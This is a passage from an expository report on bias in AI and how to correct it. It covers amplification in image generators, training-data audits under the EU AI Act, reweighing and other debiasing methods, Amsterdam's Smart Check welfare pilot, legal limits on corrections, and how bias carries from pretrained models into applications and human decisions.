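Bias amplification occurs when a model makes an imbalance in its training data worse. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that women made up 25 percent of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images but only 10 percent of the engineers in the images it generated. The paper then showed that these figures, which seem to show amplification, are misleading.

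Their study depended on a searchable corpus, a dataset with an index that lets researchers retrieve every caption containing a given word. They used a tool called WIMBD to find LAION captions that mention each of 62 occupations, and sampled 500 per occupation. They also had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Software classified the gender of the people in both sets. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, then

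amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

For engineers, this is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, excluding occupations that leaned towards men in one set of images and towards women in the other.

The explanation is that people tend to mention gender in captions when it is unexpected. Captions stated the person's gender for 68 percent of the pictures of female mechanics, against 30 percent for male mechanics. Among engineers, women made up 40 percent of the pictures whose captions mentioned gender and 10 percent of the rest. A prompt with only the word "engineer" resembles the captions without gender words, so the model reproduces the 10 percent share of women in those pictures.

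The apparent amplification shrank as the researchers made the captions and the prompts more alike.

| What the researchers compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

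The last figure understates amplification a little, because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. When the researchers used only captions without gender words as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points. So Stable Diffusion amplified the bias somewhat, but much less than the simple comparison suggests. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses that comparison, giving the 10 and 25 percent for engineers as its example of amplification.

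Whatever the explanation, someone who asks for a picture of an engineer will still get a man nine times out of ten. Comparing the images with the real workforce shows how far the data and the model together depart from reality. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) made that comparison for four versions of Stable Diffusion, using US employment statistics. On average, women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce by 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 31 points in the later SDXL and 20 points in version 3 Medium. About 48 percent of US scientists are women, but women made up at most 18 percent of the scientists in any version's images.

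### How far the data predict what a model does

Earlier studies often had to compare models with employment statistics because nobody had labelled the people in the training images. Girrbach and colleagues' labels let them compare models directly with the training data for thousands of words. For each word, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the LAION pictures whose captions contained it. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION associated the word with women, and how often two early versions of Stable Diffusion drew a woman when prompted with it.

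A straight line relating gender imbalance in the data to gender bias in the model explained 57 to 71 percent of the variation between words for CLIP, depending on the test pictures, and about 64 percent for Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as co-occurrence predicting 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias. The fit is strong evidence that the imbalance in a model follows the imbalance in its data, but it doesn't show that the data cause 60 to 70 percent of the bias. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, the line would fit perfectly, although half of the resulting bias would come from the model. The fit was weaker for a list of words with more adjectives and other general terms. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

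Other choices also affect bias in language models. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) varied the names in otherwise controlled texts and collected 1.9 billion data points on how models responded. Bias was greater in larger models and smaller after instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. An audit of the pretraining data alone would miss both effects, as well as any changes a company makes after training. For example, when DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

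Biderman, Khan and colleagues recount that episode in *Position* (2026) and argue that the field lacks a predictive theory of bias. Developers can use a model's size and planned computing power to forecast fairly accurately how well it will predict its training text, but they can't do the same for bias. The researchers give the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate recorded in US labour statistics. Matching that rate in the training images is not enough, and the researchers say that no current training method produces the desired result.

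Seshadri and colleagues' findings suggest that part of the answer is to adjust the share among captions that don't mention gender. Testing this would require retraining the model on altered data. Until researchers run more such experiments, an audit of web-scale data can identify which stereotypes to test a model for, but it can't replace the test.

### The public summary of training content

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

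The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes the form of the summary. Much of it serves copyright holders, but one stated aim is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data are, so that they can prevent discrimination. The template requires much less information than a bias audit would need.

| What an auditor needs | What the template requires |
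|---|---|
| Who appears in the data | Languages; demographic features only if the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give |
| How much each source contributes | Total size in three broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but not the exact mix |
| Which web pages the provider scraped | The top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content, or fewer for small companies |
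| What the filters removed | Measures against illegal content, and the general approach to selecting parts of large public datasets |
| The data themselves | Links to large public datasets, where available |

An auditor can't use this to calculate a group's share, a co-occurrence rate or a filter's removal rate. The links are the most useful part, because anyone can download a public dataset and test it as researchers have tested LAION. An auditor could also visit the sites listed as scraped by the provider, but would not know which pages the provider had kept. The European Commission left out such details partly to protect trade secrets.

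Few providers had published a summary of their training content by January 2026. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found four summaries from smaller providers and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded all five documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all laws on personal information.

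A good grade means that a provider filled in the form well, but readers can learn little about bias from it. Bria AI got full marks for transparency in every section on data sources, but it had used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information.

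## Correcting bias in a dataset

A developer who finds bias in a training dataset can change the data before training a model on it. In the employer's table of 10,000 past applications, 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have the label "good hire", and this is the gap to correct.

### Collecting more data

Adding records from an underrepresented group helps if the training data has too few for the model to learn the group's patterns and the new labels are correct. For example, a model that predicts heart disease may need more records from female patients because the disease can present differently in women. However, more applications judged by the same recruiters would not help the employer.

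*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that faulty labels call for different data. The employer could replace the "good hire" label with the result of a work test that every applicant takes. It could also hire a few randomly chosen applicants whom the recruiters would have rejected, and see how they do. This would supply the missing outcomes, but it would be slow and would mean accepting some bad hires.

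### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders' reweighing method leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts during training. The weight of a record is

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if group and label were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually has it.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
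|---|---|---|---|
| A, good hire | 4,000 | 0.8 × 0.46 / 0.40 = 0.92 | 3,680 |
| A, other | 4,000 | 0.8 × 0.54 / 0.40 = 1.08 | 4,320 |
| B, good hire | 600 | 0.2 × 0.46 / 0.06 = 1.53 | 920 |
| B, other | 1,400 | 0.2 × 0.54 / 0.14 = 0.77 | 1,080 |

Both groups now have a weighted "good hire" rate of 46 percent. The weights also change the rate from 38 to 46 percent in the northern district, where most B applicants live, and from 48 to 46 percent everywhere else.

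Reweighing removes the statistical link between group and label, but it doesn't identify which labels were wrong. Suppose the recruiters rejected 400 good B applicants because they distrusted foreign work experience. Those applicants' records get the same weight, 0.77, as the records of the 1,000 B applicants who really were unsuitable, and the model can still learn from them that foreign experience is a bad sign. The formula uses only the four counts, so the same counts would produce the same weights even if the recruiters had made no mistakes. Reweighing assumes that the two groups ought to have equal rates of positive labels.

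Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, explain what this does to individual predictions. For a logistic regression, a common model that predicts probabilities, the weights shift the log-odds of everyone in a group by

logit P(label) − logit P(label | group), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This holds for large samples if the model fits the data well and includes the group column. In the employer's case, the shift is −0.16 for group A and +0.69 for group B. An A applicant's predicted chance of being a good hire drops from 52 to 48 percent, while a B applicant's rises from 40 to 57 percent. If the employer interviews everyone above 50 percent, the B applicant now gets an interview and the A applicant does not. Group B's predictions shift more because the group is smaller, so the overall rate is closer to group A's.

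Reweighing can also harm a small group. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets with correct labels. In one case, 13.5 percent of a minority and 10 percent of the majority had the outcome, such as an illness. Reweighing narrowed the gap between the groups in how often the model predicted the illness, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But the share of the minority's real cases that the model missed rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement. If doctors had instead underdiagnosed the minority, its recorded rate would be too low, and reweighing might bring the predictions closer to the truth.

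### Resampling and relabelling

Resampling reaches the same totals by copying and deleting records. The employer would randomly delete 320 of group A's good hires and 320 of group B's other records, then copy 320 of A's other records and 320 of B's good hires. This works with software that can't handle weights. The copies contain no new information, though, and the model may memorise details of the few B applicants whose records are duplicated. Weerts and colleagues also warn that changing the base rates can distort risk scores, so that a score of 0.7 no longer means a 70 percent chance.

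A variant called preferential sampling copies and deletes borderline cases, on the assumption that prejudice affected those cases most. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) compared it with reweighing and random resampling on credit data. It also examined recourse, meaning how much rejected applicants would have to change about themselves to get a loan. Fairer approval decisions did not necessarily bring fairer recourse, but preferential sampling was better than the other two methods at improving both.

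*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) describes a form of relabelling called "massaging". Software first ranks everyone by how likely they are to have a "yes" label. It then switches the highest-ranked "no" labels in the disadvantaged group to "yes", and the same number of the lowest-ranked "yes" labels in the other group to "no". The employer would need to switch 320 labels in each group to bring both to 46 percent "yes".

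However, the ranking is based on the same labels suspected of bias. If recruiters marked people down for foreign experience, those people will rank lower, and the applicants the recruiters wronged will be among the last to get a new label. Massaging would also relabel as failures 320 people from group A whom supervisors had rated good. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) found that massaging removed some discrimination but was often imprecise, and sometimes overcorrected, causing discrimination against the other group.

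### Altering proxies

Feldman and colleagues, who devised the test that predicts group membership from the other columns, also proposed a way to repair columns that fail it. For a column such as years of experience, the software finds each applicant's position within their own group and gives people at the same position in both groups the same value. If the median applicant has six years in group A and four in group B, both might get five. The order within each group stays the same, but the column no longer shows which group an applicant belongs to. A partial repair moves the values only part of the way, which preserves more of the original information.

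According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), the repair assumes that a model will select both groups at similar rates if each column has a similar distribution in both. But combinations of columns may still differ between the groups, and the repair doesn't change the labels. It also erases real differences, so if two more years of experience make someone better at the job, the model can no longer take full account of them.

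The employer would also need to know every future applicant's ethnicity, because the software has to repair each new application in the same way. Reweighing requires this information only for the training data, which is easier to reconcile with the EU's limits on using it.

### Counterfactual and synthetic records

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each record that changes only the group and keeps everything else, including the label. The combined data has identical qualifications and outcomes for A and B, so the group itself no longer predicts the label. The method assumes that the rest of the record would have been the same if the person had belonged to the other group. But the copy of a B applicant from the northern district who lists a B community association would be an A applicant with the same district and association. If the employer has already deleted the group column,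 the copy is identical to the original and doesn't change the link between district and label.

Synthetic records can enlarge a group without finding more people. For example, software can create new "good hires" in group B by blending similar real ones. This assumes that the real examples are typical of the people missing from the data. All 600 of the employer's examples are people the recruiters liked, so blending them would add little information about the applicants the recruiters turned away.

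Synthetic data can also make bias worse. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested data generated with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to hide whether any particular person was in the original records. The generated data added disparities between groups. Reweighing and similar corrections removed a substantial part of these disparities along with the original bias, but reduced accuracy.

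### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighing on a model for screening real welfare applicants. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the person's home. In 2019 the city began designing the model, called Smart Check, to take over this first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

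The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 variables, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and had the city run tests for it, found weaknesses in the training data. More than half of the cases had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

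The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, towards wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

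The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications were "investigation worthy" and non-Western applicants whose applications were not, and less weight to the rest. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. The city did not try to correct the other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and everyone else grew. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city nevertheless promised that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

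In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. This time it was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. It is unclear how good this comparison was, because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications.

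Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. The applicants may have changed since the model was trained. The reversal may also be partly due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would not be statistically significant (z is about 1.8).

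Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for the consultancy Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. His criticism is fair, but the pilot had shown no gain in accuracy that would justify the risk of continuing.

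Others thought the city should never have started. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighing by nationality could leave in place discrimination against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes. He doesn't believe any technical adjustment could have made it acceptable to judge people this way. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, sees whether profiling is justified as a political question that the city's many checks had obscured.

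### How the methods compare

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight correction methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare. Combining the datasets with four types of model and various protected attributes gave 44 tasks, 32 of which involved a single attribute. In those 32, reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's average selection rate from 34.8 to 38.5 percent and lowered the advantaged group's from 48.9 to 44.6 percent. The share of deserving people selected rose by 5.5 points in the disadvantaged group and fell by 5.8 points in the advantaged group.

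MirrorFair, a newer method, creates a counterfactual copy of the dataset, trains one model on the original and another on the copy, and combines their predictions. It raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 28 of the 32 tasks, compared with 21 for reweighing, and lowered the advantaged group's average by only 1.5 points.

Some methods make groups equal by removing useful information from the data. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) tried one that learns a new representation of each person while hiding their group. On a German credit dataset, it labeled all 1,000 people "good credit", including the 300 who had been bad risks. The groups then had equal rates of good credit, but a lender could learn nothing from the labels.

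Oldfield and colleagues also found that reweighing made the groups' label rates exactly equal and that Feldman's repair barely changed them. Neither result is informative, since reweighing equalizes these rates by design and the repair doesn't change labels. *Where to Intervene?* provides a better comparison because it tested the trained models, and it also found reweighing consistently more effective than the repair.

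These rankings may not hold for an employer's data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that comparative studies keep reusing the same few datasets and that an earlier comparison found the results sensitive to how researchers split the data into training and test sets. Benchmarks also usually treat the recorded labels as correct, so a method that corrected for the recruiters' prejudice could look less accurate.

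### Levelling down

A fairness measure that compares two groups can improve because one group's results get better or because the other's get worse. Philosophers call the second route levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down is common in AI and rarely justified.

Their main example is cancer screening. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of future cancers in white patients and 60 percent in Black patients. The developer flags more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which raises their detection rate to 70 percent but causes some false alarms. Flagging even more would cause too many. The developer can still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients until their detection rate also falls to 70 percent. For every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, the model would then miss ten more, and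 no Black patient would benefit.

Bias-correction software tends to narrow the gap between groups partly by worsening results for the better-served group. Detection rates can be equal at a high or a low level, and developers usually ask for the equal solution that loses the least overall accuracy. Changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy the least. When Mittelstadt and colleagues applied reweighing to the German credit data, it narrowed the gap by improving results for women and worsening them for men. A report that gives only the size of the gap leaves out the worse results for men. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for every group instead, such as detecting at least 75 percent of cancers.

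Earlier studies of image and language models found that some corrections made results worse for everyone, or worse for the best-off group without helping the worst-off. Chen and colleagues found that in tabular data like an employer's, the disadvantaged group usually gained. But the advantaged group's losses may have been unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues applied the MirrorFair correction only to the disadvantaged group, that group kept its gains and the advantaged group lost nothing. The overall selection rate was just one percentage point higher on average than when they applied the method to everyone.

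That solution requires extra places, because an employer with 20 vacancies cannot hire more people from group B without hiring fewer from group A. And if prejudiced recruiters gave group A its advantage, it is not unjust for group A to lose it.

Minimum standards can leave large gaps between groups. A model could meet a floor of 75 percent by detecting 76 percent of cancers in one group and 99 percent in another. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that a floor suits someone who cares only that no group does too badly. Anyone who sees the remaining gap as a sign of injustice still has to test for equality. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining the two by seeking equality without pushing any group below its minimum.

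### When correcting bias is itself discrimination

A correction that moves B applicants up and A applicants down may itself be direct discrimination under EU equality law. The directives let member states permit "positive action" to make up for past disadvantage, but some national laws don't extend this permission to private companies. The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about hiring preferences. In *Kalanke* it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* it accepted a similar rule because a man could still be chosen on the basis of his individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* it struck down a university policy that allowed the hiring of a sufficiently qualified woman over a better qualified man.

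Separate cut-offs for each group are risky under these rulings because two people with the same score can get different decisions. Weerts and colleagues think a narrower version might be lawful. An employer that treats scores within 0.05 of each other as equal could prefer a woman with 0.90 to a man with 0.92 where women are underrepresented, provided someone reviews both candidates individually and can overturn the preference.

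But they argue that many corrections are not positive action. If prejudiced recruiters gave B applicants worse labels, a model that copies those labels discriminates, and removing the effect of the prejudice only stops that discrimination. The Dutch human rights institute reasoned similarly in 2023 when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

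Whether a correction is lawful may also depend on how it uses the protected attribute. Reweighing uses the attribute only during training, so a model that doesn't take it as an input applies the same rule to everyone. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that such methods may be lawful in the US, and Weerts and colleagues examine her argument in a European context. They add that a method that equalises selection rates despite real differences between groups amounts to a hidden quota.

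Whether the employer can lawfully reweigh its data therefore depends on group B's true rate, which its audit could not establish. If recruiters wrongly rejected 400 B applicants, the true rate is 50 percent, and raising the rate in the data to 46 percent only partly corrects the error. If the true rate is 30 percent, the same weights could favour less qualified B applicants over better qualified A applicants, much like the policy in *Abrahamsson*. The employer would have a stronger case with outside evidence of prejudice, for instance from a trial in which its recruiters judge identical CVs under different names.

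## Why fair data can still lead to unfair decisions

Suppose the employer's table passes every check: both groups appear in the right proportions, the labels are accurate and no column reveals anyone's ethnicity. Software trained on it can still discriminate, because its effects also depend on what it is built to predict, what the model learns from the examples, how new applicants differ from the people in the table, and whether recruiters follow its advice. The recruiters' decisions then become training data for the next version.

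### Predicting the wrong thing

US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used product that ranked patients by predicted health care costs. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

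*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* explains that white patients have better access to care and so run up higher costs than Black patients who are equally ill. For example, two people might each need $10,000 of treatment a year. One gets $9,000 of it, while the other, who lives far from a clinic, gets $6,000. A programme that admits everyone with predicted costs above $8,000 will take only the first, even if the billing records and the predictions are exactly right.

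An auditor who compared the predictions with the recorded costs would have found nothing wrong, because the model predicted costs equally well for both groups. The fault was using cost as a measure of need. Removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, though this increase was calculated, not measured in a new product. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

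In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* re-examined this case to test whether a small sample could have revealed the problem. The researchers took 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, and labelled each one by total costs, by avoidable costs and by active chronic conditions. They report that their method, AEquity, can identify the least biased of the three labels from this sample. But it can only choose among labels that somebody has recorded. An employer that gives its B staff the quieter shifts and then predicts sales per employee would need another measure of good work to compare with sales.

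### Balanced data and unbalanced predictions

A model can also pick up a bias that the labels don't contain. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained image-recognition models on the datasets COCO, which labels objects, and imSitu, which labels actions. imSitu showed women cooking twice as often as men, and models trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. They then discarded pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women.

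To measure the effect, the researchers trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the labels alone, where random guessing would be right half the time. They then had it guess from the model's outputs. Because the model makes mistakes, they kept the comparison fair by adding random errors to the true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model. Amplification is how much better the program guesses from the model's outputs than from these degraded labels.

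| Correct guesses of gender, in percent (rounded) | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true labels | 67.7 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 54.0 |
| From the labels with random errors | 60.5 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| From the model's outputs | 70.5 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 74.8 |
| Amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Balancing the data removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but amplification did not change. Balancing helped somewhat on COCO, where the model's outputs revealed less about gender than before. On imSitu, the amount they revealed barely changed.

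Wang and colleagues think the models rely on features of the pictures that nobody labelled, so nobody could balance the data for them. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, so the model would then label women as cooking too often.

Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156, and the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 53.8 to 42.9. Changing the training method worked better. The researchers penalised the model whenever another network could predict gender from the model's internal representation of a picture. Amplification fell to 4.6 points in COCO and 6.6 in imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points.

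Newer models have not simply outgrown the problem, as the comparison of Stable Diffusion versions in *Newer Is Not Fairer* showed.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within months. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, retested them and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of these women, respectively.

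Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier, so the new data can't explain all of the improvement. The retest also used the same photographs as the first audit, which the companies knew about by then. Still, the gaps shrank a great deal. More varied pictures probably help most when a model was trained on too few faces of a certain kind, and less when it has learned to rely on a misleading cue.

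### From a general model to a particular task

Developers often fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained, which means they train it further on examples of their own task. Researchers call bias in the pretrained model upstream bias and bias in the finished application downstream bias. If upstream bias reliably predicted downstream bias, one audit of a popular model could protect everyone who builds on it.

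*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with related words close together. The usual test for bias in the embeddings themselves, WEAT, measures whether, for example, male words are closer to career words than female words are. The researchers made some embeddings more biased and others less, then used them in hundreds of models that either worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution) or detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

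They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. The correlation was clearest for coreference, but only with word2vec, one of the two embedding algorithms. The choice of algorithm could reverse the bias. When the embeddings were trained on unmodified English tweets, the models' precision for hate speech aimed at men was 10 points higher than for hate speech aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

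Some of the mismatch came from the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words from the downstream tests, so that the embedding and downstream tests measured the same bias. Correlations were then moderate to high for coreference, but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even where WEAT showed no bias, the coreference models had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that such correlations can be fragile. A strong correlation from earlier research disappeared when the researchers measured upstream bias on a different dataset (r² was 0.025, so one measure explained 2.5 percent of the variation in the other).

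In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to recognise people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography had used "he" as when it had used "she". Reducing bias in the pretrained model before fine-tuning left that ratio roughly the same. So did replacing the pretrained model's weights with random ones, although this made the model less accurate.

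The fine-tuning data explained more than upstream bias did. When women's share of the biographies in an occupation was 10 percent higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5 percent higher. A large cut in upstream bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent. But balancing the fine-tuning data hardly changed the pretrained model's bias. Including equal numbers of male and female surgeons doesn't change how people write about them, and the model can still learn bias from the wording.

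In a second task, detecting toxic comments, Steed and colleagues did find some effect of upstream bias. Adding noise to the pretrained model modestly reduced the typical bias against comments that mentioned particular identities, but it did not reduce the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay".

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more encouraging results. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with a bias correction, then on another without it, and found that the benefit could carry over to the second task. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own findings, because the correction happened during fine-tuning, which can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier.

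*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Its review of earlier work adds that upstream tests can disagree, and that a better score may not change a model's behaviour. An employer that builds its ranking tool on a general-purpose model therefore has to test the finished tool, whatever the supplier's audit found.

### When the population changes

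Fairness measured on one population may not carry over to another. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 12,024 skin cases from two US states to choose among 26 common conditions and a category for everything else. On new US cases, the share of patients whose condition was among the model's top three guesses differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap between age groups was 12.86 points.

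An accuracy gap between age groups can open even if the model recognises each condition as well as before. Suppose it recognises eczema 95 percent of the time and sun damage 70 percent of the time, regardless of age. If a tenth of both young and old patients have sun damage and the rest have eczema, the model is right for 92.5 percent of each group. In a sunnier country where half of the older patients have sun damage but still only a tenth of the young do, it is right for 82.5 percent of the older patients, 10 points lower than for the young.

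Schrouff and colleagues tested for three kinds of change. First, they compared the patients' age and sex and found that the Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 for the US patients. Next, they reweighted the data to make the two populations comparable in age and sex, and found that three conditions were not equally common in both. Finally, they found that the images differed even between patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. Among women over 65 with one type of growth, for example, the typical US case had three photographs and the typical Colombian case had five.

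Reweighting the training data by age would therefore have addressed only part of the problem. Everything had changed in this case, and many correction methods assume that only one thing has.

Patient populations can differ even within one hospital. In a second experiment, the researchers took the records of 17,641 patients from the general intensive care units of a Boston hospital and trained a model on 80 percent of them to predict who would stay more than three days. They then tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the model underserved patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and overserved them in the cardiac units. An auditor who looked only at the size of the gap would have missed this change.

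A comparison of new applicants with the training data, like the one Schrouff and colleagues made, could show whether a change in applicants helped to reverse the bias in Amsterdam's welfare pilot.

### What people do with the advice

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights, on the assumption that a person will notice a discriminatory recommendation and overrule it. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

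The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They used the results to train AI systems to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" systems left out both. Each professional then chose between 12 pairs of applicants, either alone or with advice from one of the systems. Those who got advice knew which kind of system it came from, and those with a generic system had read a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

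The warning didn't help much. Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women, but with the discriminatory system they preferred men. The discriminatory system also pushed their choices against Italians. The fair system removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants often overruled both systems. Even when a system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Overruling the AI did not remove its bias, and participants' own preferences for a gender or nationality affected their choices just as much with the AI as without it. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked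 for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The experiment was very different from a real hiring decision. Participants earned about 5 euros, never met the applicants, and had information about the system that a recruiter might not get. The "fair" systems may not have been entirely fair, since they still used age and income, which can be proxies for gender.

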